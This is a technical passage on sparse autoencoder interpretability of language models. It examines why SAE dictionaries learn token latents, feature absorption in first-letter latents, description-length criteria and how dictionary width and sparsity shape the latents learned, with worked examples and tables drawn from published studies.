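Dorrell also derives a test for whether more latents would lower the loss. In the paper's notation the penalty is $2\lambda$ times the L1 norm, so each active latent falls short by $\lambda$. An optimum for a given width can't be improved by adding latents if

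$$\max_i \|x^{(i)} - \hat{x}^{(i)}\| \leq \lambda$$

where $i$ runs over the datapoints. The four-latent code for "short" fails. Each latent falls short by $\lambda$, so the residual is $\lambda(f_1+f_2+f_3+f_4)$, which has length $2\lambda$ and points exactly along the missing token latent. Any code fails in the same way if two latents with different directions are active on one datapoint. Bloom's dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small averages about 65 active latents per token, so it is nowhere near the limit, and more width should go on lowering its loss.

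However, the loss doesn't determine how many latents each token gets. Two latents with the same decoder direction could divide the occurrences of "short" between them, one firing in legal text and the other everywhere else, without changing L0 or L1. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that latents in an exact reconstruction can share a decoder direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together.

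### Competition when the dictionary is narrow

Most of the dictionaries in the published counts are too narrow for a full lookup table with one latent per vocabulary item. GPT-2 has 50,257 vocabulary items and Bloom's dictionaries have 24,576 latents, or 0.49 per item. At layer 0 the ratio is closer to 0.39 because a fifth of the latents are dead. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 vocabulary items, so a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 latents has one for every 16 items, and a dictionary of 65,536 has one for every four. The widest dictionaries are large enough. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one on GPT-4 with 16 million latents, enough to give each vocabulary item many latents.

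In a narrow dictionary, a token latent has to reduce the loss by more than any other latent that could take its place. Suppose a dictionary already has latents for the four features of "short" and room for one more. With $\lambda = 0.2$ as before, a token latent reduces the loss by 0.37 each time "short" occurs. The alternative is a latent for a rare feature, also of strength 1, that the dictionary doesn't yet cover. That latent reduces the loss from 1 to 0.19, or by 0.81, each time the rare feature occurs. The token latent therefore reduces the total loss more if "short" occurs more than about 2.2 times as often as the rare feature.

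With a stronger penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the two savings are 1.25 and 0.25, so the token latent does better even if "short" is only a quarter as common as the other feature. This illustrates Till's warning that a sparse dictionary may miss a rare feature altogether because combinations of common ones have taken the available latents. Frequent tokens should get their own latents before rarer tokens, which should have to share.

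Small experiments support the argument, but not conclusively. Under Till's post, one reader described a toy model with known features in which the SAE learned only combinations and none of the individual features, but said this didn't prove that larger models behave the same way. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (March 2024) described a longer test, using data generated from sets of features that occur together. A commenter showed that the directions its designers had called features in the first dataset weren't the natural directions of the data, and one of the designers agreed that the SAE was not really learning composed features there.

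Till suggested penalising overlap between decoder directions, since a latent for a combination of features must point partly towards each of them. In the "short" example, the token latent has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the four feature directions. Another commenter tried the penalty on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at nearly the same L0. Much of the overlap was apparently unnecessary for reconstruction, although the score doesn't show whether the new latents were individual features.

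### What changes after attention

After attention, the vector at "short" is the sum of a part that depends on the token and a part that depends on the surrounding text. A single latent for the whole vector would then have to represent one particular passage. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are $50{,}257^{128}$ possible 128-token passages, which is far too many for an exact lookup table.

The token part still recurs, however. If other latents handle the context, merging the four features of "short" still saves three active latents and two units of L1. Token latents should therefore remain worthwhile after the first block as long as a substantial part of the vector is the same at every occurrence of the token, but become less so as later layers replace that part with something that varies by context. With enough width, the same saving also applies to a token together with a common context. Till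 uses this to explain the latents that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing. These aren't pure token latents, but a detector that looks only at which tokens activate a latent would probably count them.

The sparsity argument predicts that token latents are most common at the embedding, up to the limit set by dictionary width, and become less common with depth. The decline would partly reflect the model, because it depends on how much of the activation vector the token alone still determines. The argument does not predict the rate of decline, which would require measuring that share at each layer. It also allows token latents to become more common again near the output. If the vector there has a fixed part whenever the model is about to predict a particular word, a latent for that word improves sparsity as much as a latent for the current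 word.

We can't tell from this argument whether the model treats "short" as a single unit or as four features that later layers read separately, because the residual stream could contain the same vector either way.

### Description length as an alternative

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that sparsity is a poor stand-in for simplicity. They propose choosing the dictionary with the shortest description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the activations to someone who has the decoder. With $D$ latents and $B$ bits for the strength of each active one, the approximate upper bound per token is

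$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0 \,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A wider dictionary usually lowers $L_0$ but raises $\log_2 D$, because identifying one latent among more takes more bits. For Bloom's layer-8 dictionary, with an $L_0$ of 65, about 25,000 latents and 7 bits per activation, the bound is 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits.

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token sequence. That figure seems to come from multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. Identifying the sequence takes about 1,999 bits and the activation takes 7, so the formula gives about 2,006. The sparse extreme therefore needs roughly 40% more bits than Bloom's dictionary, not ten times as many. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is also a little unfair to both extremes,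 because they are lossless while Bloom's dictionary explains only 93% of the variance.

The two criteria can disagree about merging. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can have three latents that never fire together, for A alone, B alone and both. The three-latent version always has the lower L0. Its description length depends on how often A and B coincide:

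| Inputs with both A and B | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The combined latent makes the code sparser, but it wastes bits if the features are independent. If they nearly always occur together, it is worth having for both sparsity and saving bits.

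The team's experiment with images of handwritten digits shows a similar effect. Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, the sparsest and widest had latents that looked like whole digits from the training data. The dictionary with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that many digits could share.

Minimising description length probably wouldn't break tokens into reusable features at the embedding. No two handwritten digits are identical, but every "short" has the same embedding, so its latent needs no bits for strength. Picking one of 50,257 tokens takes at most 15.6 bits, whereas picking four features from a list of 1,000 takes about 40 by the same formula, even with fixed strengths. A better code could use fewer bits, but any code that identifies the token needs at least as many, on average, as the entropy of the token distribution. A lookup table that codes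 each latent separately comes within about 1.4 bits of that minimum. Its decoder takes around 270 million bits for GPT-2, but over a billion training tokens this adds only about a quarter of a bit per token. Description length is therefore a very weak reason to avoid memorising tokens, although it is a good reason to avoid memorising passages.

### Where real dictionaries depart from the theory

Some theoretical results are more favourable to SAEs. Dorrell cites Tang and colleagues (2025), who show that recovering the true features is the only way to minimise an approximate version of the loss, and Cui and colleagues (2026), who prove recovery under other conditions. Both results assume that features are very sparse. If two features are almost never active together, a combined latent does little to reduce the sparsity penalty. Token embeddings violate this assumption badly, because all of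 a token's features are active together whenever the token appears.

The one-latent-per-datapoint result assumes that the activations take whatever values minimise the loss, but a trained SAE is not guaranteed to get close to those values. Dorrell checked this in Bloom's layer-8 dictionary. At an optimum, the reconstruction should fall short by $\lambda$ in the direction of each active latent. The training settings imply a typical shortfall of 2.32, and the median over latents was 2.38.

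The same dictionary also met a second condition, that no latent should fire only while another is active. Among about 14 million pairs of frequently active latents, none violated this condition on text like the training data, but 146 did when Dorrell applied the dictionary to activations from layer 4. The test is lenient, because a single token on which one latent fires without the other can be enough for a pair to pass. Both results suggest that the dictionary is close to a local optimum for its width, which is a much weaker property than being close to the global optimum for a dictionary of unlimited width.

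A real encoder also has to compute in a single step which latents to activate. In the discussion of Till's post, one participant doubted that a one-layer encoder could stop a token latent from firing on nearby vectors unless all vectors had the same length. For a ReLU latent to single out a vector, the vector only has to lie outside the convex hull of the others, meaning that it isn't a weighted average of them. Random vectors in 768 dimensions easily meet this condition. If each entry has a standard deviation of 1, a vector is about 28 units long, and none of 50,000 others is likely to extend more than about 5 units in its direction. Real embeddings of related words are closer together, which leaves less room for a threshold.

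Turning the other latents off is harder. The token latent for "short" makes the code sparser only if the four feature latents stop firing on that word, so their encoders need negative weights that cancel their input on "short" and, ideally, nowhere else. The latent for words beginning with S could use the encoder row $f_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}(f_2 + f_3 + f_4)$. Its input is then 0 on "short" and 1 on a word that has only the first feature. But on a common word beginning with S, which has two of the four features, the input is 2/3, so the latent fires a third too weakly. The latent also fails to fire on "short", even though it otherwise seems to represent a general property. Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in real dictionaries when they tested latents for first letters.

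## Feature absorption by token latents

Chanin and colleagues attribute the gaps in first-letter latents to feature absorption, in which a token latent takes over the direction of a general feature. Ordinary feature splitting replaces a general latent with narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. Absorption leaves the general latent in the dictionary, where it still seems to respond to the whole category but misses some cases.

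### Why a gap lowers the loss

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction $f_1$ and the word "short" by a direction $f_2$, both of unit length and perpendicular to each other. Every "short" starts with S, so the activation on "short" is $f_1 + f_2$. Other S words contain $f_1$ without $f_2$. In this example the model has a feature for the word itself, so a token latent for "short" belongs in the dictionary. Two dictionaries can each reconstruct all of these words perfectly:

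| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| General latent, encoder | $f_1$ | $f_1 - f_2$ |
| General latent, decoder | $f_1$ | $f_1$ |
| Token latent, encoder | $f_2$ | $\sqrt{2}\,f_2$ |
| Token latent, decoder | $f_2$ | $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| L0 on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

In the absorbing dictionary, the general latent has a negative weight on $f_2$, which cancels its input on "short". The token latent then supplies both directions. This reduces the number of active latents by one and L1 by 0.59 each time "short" occurs, and the general latent still fires at strength 1 on all other S words.

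Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in an appendix. They define a family of dictionaries by a number $\delta$, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The general latent has the encoder row $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the decoder direction $f_1$. The token latent has the encoder row $f_2$ and the decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$. On "short", the general latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the token latent at 1, so the reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$:

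$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is. The expected L1 penalty is then

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so the sparsity penalty favours full absorption whenever the specific feature occurs at all.

In the proof, the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 1, rather than to 1.41, because the token latent's decoder direction grows from length 1 to $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty doesn't include that growth. SAE training normally prevents the growth, but absorption still lowers the penalty without it. With unit-length directions, the token latent fires at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ and the penalty on "short" becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ increases from 0 to 1. The proof compares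 only dictionaries within this family, so it shows that absorption has a lower penalty than the faithful dictionary, but not that it has a lower penalty than every alternative.

In a top-k SAE, the number of active latents stays at 2 until $\delta$ reaches 1, but partial absorption can still reduce the error when k is small. If the general latent is not among the top k on "short", the squared error is 1 without absorption and $(1-\delta)^2$ with it.

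### Toy models with known features

Chanin and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data. They placed four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, gave each a strength of 1, and trained an L1 SAE with four latents on 100 million samples. The first feature was active on 25% of samples and each of the others on 5%. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

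The team then made the second feature fire only when the first did, still in 5% of samples. The first feature's latent now stayed off whenever the second feature was active, and the second latent's decoder direction became a combination of both features. The SAE still recovered the two independent features correctly. The dictionary had exactly the right width, and the hierarchy alone caused the change.

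In two further experiments, the team found partial absorption, in which the general latent fires weakly instead of switching off. The table gives the activations on an input that contains both features at strength 1. The middle two rows are the team's measurements, and the first and last come from the calculation above.

| Setting | $\delta$ | General latent | Specific latent | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
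| No absorption | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Specific feature sometimes occurs alone | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.72 | 2 |
| General feature varies in strength | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 1.49 | 2 |
| Full absorption | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

The measured activations match the formula for unit-length decoders almost exactly. When the general feature varied in strength, the specific latent supplied a fixed 0.78 and the general latent supplied any remainder. The general latent fired at 0.12 when the feature's strength was 0.90 and did not fire when the strength was 0.75.

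In the other experiment, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, which reduced the absorbed share to about a third. More absorption would have added too much of the general direction on inputs where the general feature was absent.

Absorption was also clear in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. This experiment used 12 features and a budget of two active latents per input. At the stated firing rates, an average of 2.14 features are active, slightly over the budget. Full absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the budget. A larger budget might therefore have produced less absorption.

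In all these cases, a latent's encoder and decoder no longer match. The general latent's decoder direction is still correct, so someone who looked only at decoder directions would miss the gap. The specific latent's encoder responds to the right feature, but its decoder adds a second one.

Chanin and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry might help researchers detect absorption, although it can have other causes. It could also be hard to see in practice. In the two-feature example, full absorption lowers the cosine between each latent's encoder and decoder from 1 to 0.71. But if the word's own feature is five times as strong as the first-letter feature, a small negative weight is enough to keep the general latent from firing, and the cosine falls only to 0.98.

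### The missing "short" in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that give a few worked examples and then ask for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the letter from the residual stream at the word's position. Each probe gives a direction for its letter, which they compared with the latents of the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

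Latent 6510 in a layer-3 dictionary looks like a "starts with S" latent. Its F1 score, which combines how often it is right when it fires with the share of S words it fires on, is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 in the same dictionary, the token latent for "short", fires instead.

Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

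The team then tested whether the model uses that contribution. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the correct letter's logit fell relative to the average logit of the other letters. They kept the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that nothing else would change. Removing latent 1085 had an effect above 6, while removing any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. After they took the S direction out of latent 1085's decoder, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

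This experiment is good evidence about the model as well as the dictionary. When Gemma spells "short", it relies on a direction that the word shares with other S words, and the dictionary includes that direction in its token latent for "short". A token latent therefore doesn't show that later layers treat the token as a single unit. The experiment covers one word in one dictionary, so the team needed a measure they could apply more widely.

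### The absorption rate and the SAEBench score

To calculate their absorption rate, Chanin and colleagues first find the latents that best detect a given letter. A dictionary can have several, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L. The team adds latents to a small classifier one at a time, as long as each raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the selected latents fires.

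A word counts as a case of absorption if removing one particular latent reduces the correct letter's score much more than removing any other. That latent must lead the next one by at least 1.0 and have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words that show absorption}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

If the probe identifies 1,000 S words, the main latents miss 150 and 60 of those pass the test, the rate is 6%.

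The team chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but they report that results change little within wide ranges, such as 0.5 to 3.0 for the required lead. They consider the rate an underestimate because it leaves out words on which a main latent fires even slightly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about layer 18, attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so changes at the word's own position have little effect.

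Karvonen and colleagues revised the measure for SAEBench so that it would work at every layer. They replaced the removal test with each latent's contribution along the probe direction. If the main latents contribute $M$ and the other latents contribute $A$, the score for a word is

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

A word scores zero if the probe misclassifies it or if the main latents supply the whole letter direction. The overall score is the average over the words the probe classifies correctly. In the two-feature example, the general latent supplies $1-\delta$ and the token latent supplies $\delta$, so the score equals $\delta$. Partial absorption of 0.78 would score 0.78, but it would add nothing to the original absorption rate.

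The revised score captures more cases but is looser. Under the published settings, $A$ includes every other active latent with a positive contribution, however small. Negative contributions don't offset these, so accidental overlaps with the probe can raise the score without real absorption. The score also lacks the causal evidence that made the "short" example convincing.

SAEBench tests words from the model's vocabulary and weights them equally, so its score doesn't measure the share of running text that absorption affects. That share could well be higher, because frequent words are more likely to have their own token latents.

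### Width, sparsity and training method

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, and it varied greatly between letters.

Karvonen and colleagues found the same two trends with their own score. They trained seven kinds of SAE with between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and absorption increased with width in all seven kinds, though only slightly in one. Absorption also increased with width in Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents. A higher L0 reduced absorption. Accidental overlaps can't easily explain that reduction, because more active latents should create more overlaps.

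Choosing a higher L0 doesn't solve the problem. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in very sparse dictionaries are precise but miss many words that start with their letter, while those in dense dictionaries catch most of these words but also fire on others. No Gemma Scope dictionary matched the linear probe.

Absorption also depends on the training method. In SAEBench, the standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had the worst absorption. P-Anneal SAEs consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs, even though Gated SAEs preserve the model's predictions better. Ranking dictionaries by reconstruction quality would therefore not show which have the fewest gaps.

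### Dictionaries designed to reduce absorption

The best absorption scores in SAEBench came from Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest set of latents has to reconstruct the activation by itself, as does each larger set that contains it. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest set and the "short" latent appears only in a larger one. If the "starts with S" latent stops firing on "short", the squared error of the smallest dictionary rises by 1, which usually outweighs the $0.59\lambda$ reduction in the full code's sparsity penalty.

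Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs beat the others by 30–40% on their clearest measures, including absorption. Matryoshka was also the design whose absorption barely worsened with width. Its advantage is greatest at an L0 of roughly 40 to 200 and often disappears above that. It also reconstructs activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK. The nesting doesn't prevent absorption between latents in the same set, so if a token is frequent enough to have a latent in the smallest dictionary, that latent could still absorb general features there.

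*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the network. Each top-level latent has its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 sublatents, and a sublatent can fire only when its parent does, so a "short" sublatent of "starts with S" can't fire in its parent's place. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, this design had less first-letter absorption than a standard top-k SAE, and absorption grew more slowly with width. But each sublatent has only one parent, so the design doesn't prevent "short" from absorbing other features it implies, such as "adjective" and "size".

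The team also compared the eight strongest latents at the end of the same sentence in different languages. For English and French, the number of latents that differed, out of a possible 16, fell from 9.8 with the standard SAE to 8.4 with the hierarchical one. Across all six language pairs, the reduction was between 14% and 20%. This suggests less duplication between languages, although it doesn't measure absorption directly.

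Their training loss includes a penalty that pushes each latent's encoder to be perpendicular to every other latent's decoder. This may sound like a remedy for absorption, but in the two-feature case it has no effect. The general latent's encoder and the token latent's decoder satisfy

$$(f_1 - \delta f_2) \cdot (f_2 + \delta f_1) = \delta - \delta = 0$$

whatever the value of $\delta$. The penalty is therefore zero with full absorption and with none. Muchane and colleagues say they are unsure whether it makes latents easier to combine, though it did prevent dead latents.

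A penalty on overlap between decoder directions, like the one Till proposed, would distinguish the two dictionaries. The decoder directions of the general and token latents have a cosine similarity of 0 in the faithful dictionary and 0.71 in the absorbing one. But real features may also overlap, and the penalty would push their latents apart too.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) mentions another option, using the same weights for the encoder and decoder. The general latent would then have to detect S words with $f_1$ itself. Its input would be 1 on "short", as on other S words, so no threshold could turn it off on "short" alone.

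Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace single latents with groups that each cover a small subspace. Sparsity applies to the number of active groups, so turning off one direction inside an active group does not reduce that number. Dalili and Mahdavi report less absorption than in standard SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but worse reconstruction in the GPT-2 comparisons with matched budgets.

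### Whether absorption creates token latents

Absorption changes what a token latent encodes, but it doesn't necessarily add token latents to the dictionary. The toy SAE of Chanin and colleagues has four latents with or without absorption, and the latent for the more specific feature fires on the same inputs either way. If a model has a feature for "short", a good dictionary will have a latent for it whether or not that latent also encodes the first letter.

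If the model instead has no such feature and represents "short" only as a sum of general ones, a dictionary with latents for all the general features can already reconstruct the word. An additional token latent then lowers the loss only by stopping the general latents from firing, so it exists because of absorption. Its decoder direction is not enough to tell which case applies, because a latent that has absorbed everything the token implies points along the whole token vector in both.

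The hierarchical dictionaries show that less absorption needn't mean fewer token latents. Muchane and colleagues give the example of a top-level latent for airports with a sublatent for the token "airport". In another example, a word activates both a latent for syllables that sound like "pay" and its sublatent for the token "Pey". The token latents remain in these examples, but they no longer replace the general ones.

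Absorption could also change how many token latents are counted without changing the number of latents. The decoder-based detector of Cho and colleagues compares each latent's direction with the token embeddings. Suppose "short" has the embedding $f_1 + f_2$ and another S word has $f_1 + g$, where $g$ is specific to that word. A token latent that points along $f_2$ has a cosine of 0.71 with "short" and 0 with the other word. After full absorption, the cosines are 1 and 0.5. The latent now matches its token more closely, but the relative gap between its two best matches has shrunk from 1 to 0.5. Since the detector requires both a high cosine and a large gap, absorption could make it start or stop counting a latent.

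An activation-based detector might misclassify a general latent as a token latent if token latents have taken over most of the common words in its category. The general latent's strongest remaining activations could then come largely from one word.

### Absorption and depth

A token latent can fully absorb a feature only if the token always implies it. Spelling meets this condition, and so does part of speech for words that have only one. The feature "this text is about finance" doesn't, so a pure token latent can't fully absorb it.

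Chanin and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in absorption by layer in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, although token latents should absorb the most in early layers, where the residual stream holds the least context. If absorption were the only cause of an excess of token latents near the input, the absorption rate they measured should probably have been higher there.

The result is weaker evidence than it appears. A word's first letter never changes, so the token implies the tested feature at every layer. The test doesn't measure how many other features the token implies at each layer. It also misses partial absorption, which will make up more of the absorption in deeper layers if the strength of the first-letter feature varies more there.

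The Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B also have little excess of token latents in early layers to explain. By Cho and colleagues' decoder-based count, token latents make up a slightly smaller share of latents in layer 0 than in the last layer. Llama Scope has a clearer decline across layers, but Chanin and colleagues didn't measure absorption there. Comparing absorption and token latents layer by layer in Llama Scope would be a better test.

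### General features that are not about spelling

Most of this evidence concerns first letters, so the general feature is itself lexical. In principle, semantic features should be absorbed in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues give "pig" and "mammal" as an example, since every pig is a mammal. But a word's meaning is less fixed than its spelling. "Apple" always starts with A, but it isn't a fruit in a text about computers. In the toy experiment, a 5% rate of exceptions reduced the absorbed share to a third, which suggests that ambiguous words should absorb semantic features only partially.

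Few tests of absorption have used semantic features. Dalili and Mahdavi report that, on GPT-2, what they call concept families show less absorption in their grouped dictionaries than in standard SAEs, which implies that standard SAEs show some. Muchane and colleagues describe a general "rankings" latent that seems not to fire in some cases where a "University Rankings" latent fires instead, but this is a single example.

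Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study families of nouns from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They use "absorption" for something close to the reverse, in which a general latent replaces the specific ones. In their model, each specific concept has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the family direction, such as fruit, $r_i$ is unique to the concept, and all of these have unit length and are perpendicular. If $k$ members of the family are active together, encoding them separately costs $\lambda k$ in an L0 penalty. Encoding only the family costs $\lambda$ plus a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The general latent is therefore cheaper when

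$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

For a single word, $k$ is normally 1, and the formula gives no finite threshold. Using a latent for "apple" gives a loss of $\lambda$, while using a latent for fruit alone gives $\lambda + \alpha^2$, so the specific latent always has the lower loss. Its direction already includes $v$, which is what Chanin and colleagues call absorption. The theory thus predicts token latents at single-word positions, and general latents only where the vector combines several members of a family.

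Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on public top-k dictionaries for the small language model Pythia-160M. For each family, they measured how much better the dictionary's decoder directions matched the family as a whole than its individual members. This gap followed the order the theory predicts, with correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11 on families they hadn't used to develop the measure. The result didn't hold for groups of unrelated words. But the controls didn't match words for frequency or similar spelling, so lexical effects could still contribute.

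The study doesn't test whether a fruit latent fails to fire on "apple", so it can't replace the first-letter test, but its results by depth are still relevant. The pattern was strong at layers 6 and 11, weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3. If Pythia-160M has not built strong semantic categories by layer 3, its earliest token latents have little semantic content to absorb, and most of what they do absorb must be closer to spelling and word form.

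## Dictionary width, feature splitting and the sparsity level

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries become wider and sparser. Width and sparsity could also affect how many token latents a dictionary has. Researchers choose both settings, so if the number of token latents changes with them, it partly reflects those choices.

### How one latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of many widths on the same layer. As Leask and colleagues recount, one of the smaller dictionaries had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one fired on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ASCII, or plain text. The latent had therefore split partly by type of character and partly by what the string encoded, which can't be determined from a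 single character.

Other latents split by subject. A latent for mathematical text in a small dictionary split into latents for particular kinds of mathematics in larger ones. Templeton and colleagues found latents for individual chemical elements that their smaller dictionary lacked. An element is a concept, but writers usually refer to it by one name, so a latent for it could easily be mistaken for a token latent.

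Whether a latent splits by word or by context depends on which kind of variation it reconstructs worst. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one latent for four colour words, which appear equally often in four kinds of text. The activation on word $i$ in text of kind $j$ is $v + t_i + c_j$. Here $v$ is a unit vector for colour, $t_i$ has length $a$ and is specific to the word, $c_j$ has length $b$ and is specific to the kind of text, and all of these vectors are perpendicular. If no other latent helps and there is no sparsity penalty, the best single latent points along the average activation and leaves a squared error of

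$$\tfrac{3}{4}(a^2 + b^2)$$

Four latents, one per word, reduce the error to $\tfrac{3}{4}b^2$, while four latents, one per kind of text, reduce it to $\tfrac{3}{4}a^2$. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, the error falls from 0.60 to 0.12 if the latent splits by word, but only to 0.48 if it splits by context. Early layers are probably like this, because the token accounts for most of the variation there. If $b$ is larger than $a$ in later layers, the same colour latent should split into semantic latents instead.

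A token latent can also split. Sixteen latents, one for each word in each kind of text, would leave no error. Bricken's team found separate latents of this kind for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing. In a very wide dictionary, pure token latents could therefore become a smaller share of the total as narrower latents replace them. An activation-based detector would probably miss this change, because it would count the narrower latents as token latents too.

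### How the share of token latents changes with width

Cho and colleagues compared GPT-2 Small dictionaries with 4, 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the model has dimensions. The share of token latents rose from 0.8% in the narrowest to 1.48% in the widest, roughly in proportion to $W^{0.3}$, where $W$ is the width. The paper describes this as a sublinear increase, which is true of the share but not of the number of token latents. The number is the share times the width, so it grows roughly as $W^{1.3}$:

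| Width | Latents | Share | Token latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 768 | 3,072 | 0.8% | about 25 |
| 32 × 768 | 24,576 | 1.48% | 364 |

The dictionary becomes eight times as wide, while the number of token latents rises about fifteenfold. If their share had stayed at 0.8%, the widest dictionary would have had about 197 token latents. Even so, the detector identifies only about 1.6% of the 21,504 additional latents as token latents.

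The 1.48% figure divides the number of token latents across all twelve layers by the width of one layer's dictionary, and the other percentages may be calculated the same way. If so, the fifteenfold increase still holds, but it mostly describes layer 0. A layer-0 dictionary of 3,072 latents has one for every 16 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and a dictionary of 24,576 has one for every two. More tokens should get their own latents as the dictionary widens, whatever the model later does with those tokens. The appendix that reports the percentages gives neither the layers nor the L0 of the narrower dictionaries, so differences in sparsity could also contribute to the increase.

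The paper's comparison of two Gemma Scope widths at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is inconclusive because both shares are close to the decoder-based detector's 1% ceiling.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied a deeper layer with a different method. They gave GPT-2 Small each vocabulary item after only the beginning-of-text marker. For layer 8 dictionaries of increasing width, they counted how many items activated each latent with a strength above 5. The smallest dictionaries had no room for latents that respond to one or a few tokens. Medium-sized dictionaries had latents that each covered several tokens, and in the largest ones the latents became specific to individual tokens.

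This trend is stronger evidence that width affects more than the embeddings than the series from Cho and colleagues, since layer 8 comes after eight rounds of attention. But a latent that fires on only one isolated token may respond to other things in running text, such as a phrase or a topic. The fixed threshold could also matter, because a latent that merges several features fires more strongly than separate latents for each feature, so it can exceed the threshold of 5 when they don't. The method therefore shows that wider dictionaries have more latents tied to particular tokens, but not how many of these fire regardless of context.

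### Why no width gives the right units

Leask's team asked whether a dictionary of any width could give canonical units, their term for a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They moved latents between dictionaries of different widths to test whether widening a dictionary only divides existing latents more finely. If it did, researchers could pick a level of detail and trust that every dictionary described the same underlying features.

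Their main test used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. For each latent in a wider dictionary, they found the most similar decoder direction in a narrower one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they classed the latent as novel. Otherwise they classed it as a reconstruction latent, which largely repeats information already in the narrower dictionary. Adding a novel latent to the narrower dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, but adding a reconstruction latent usually made it worse because the dictionary then supplied the same information twice. They therefore used reconstruction latents to replace their counterparts in the narrower dictionary.

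Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of these fires on "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary is only about 0.3. When it is active, reconstruction error is 0.59 higher than at other times for the smallest dictionary, but only 0.29 higher for the dictionary that has the latent. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete. The information a wider dictionary adds needn't be abstract, since "make sure" is a fixed phrase.

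Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the narrower dictionary at once. Feature splitting can't explain this, because a latent that results from a split should have one parent. Leask and colleagues illustrate another explanation with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one, which is the same saving in active latents that favours token latents.

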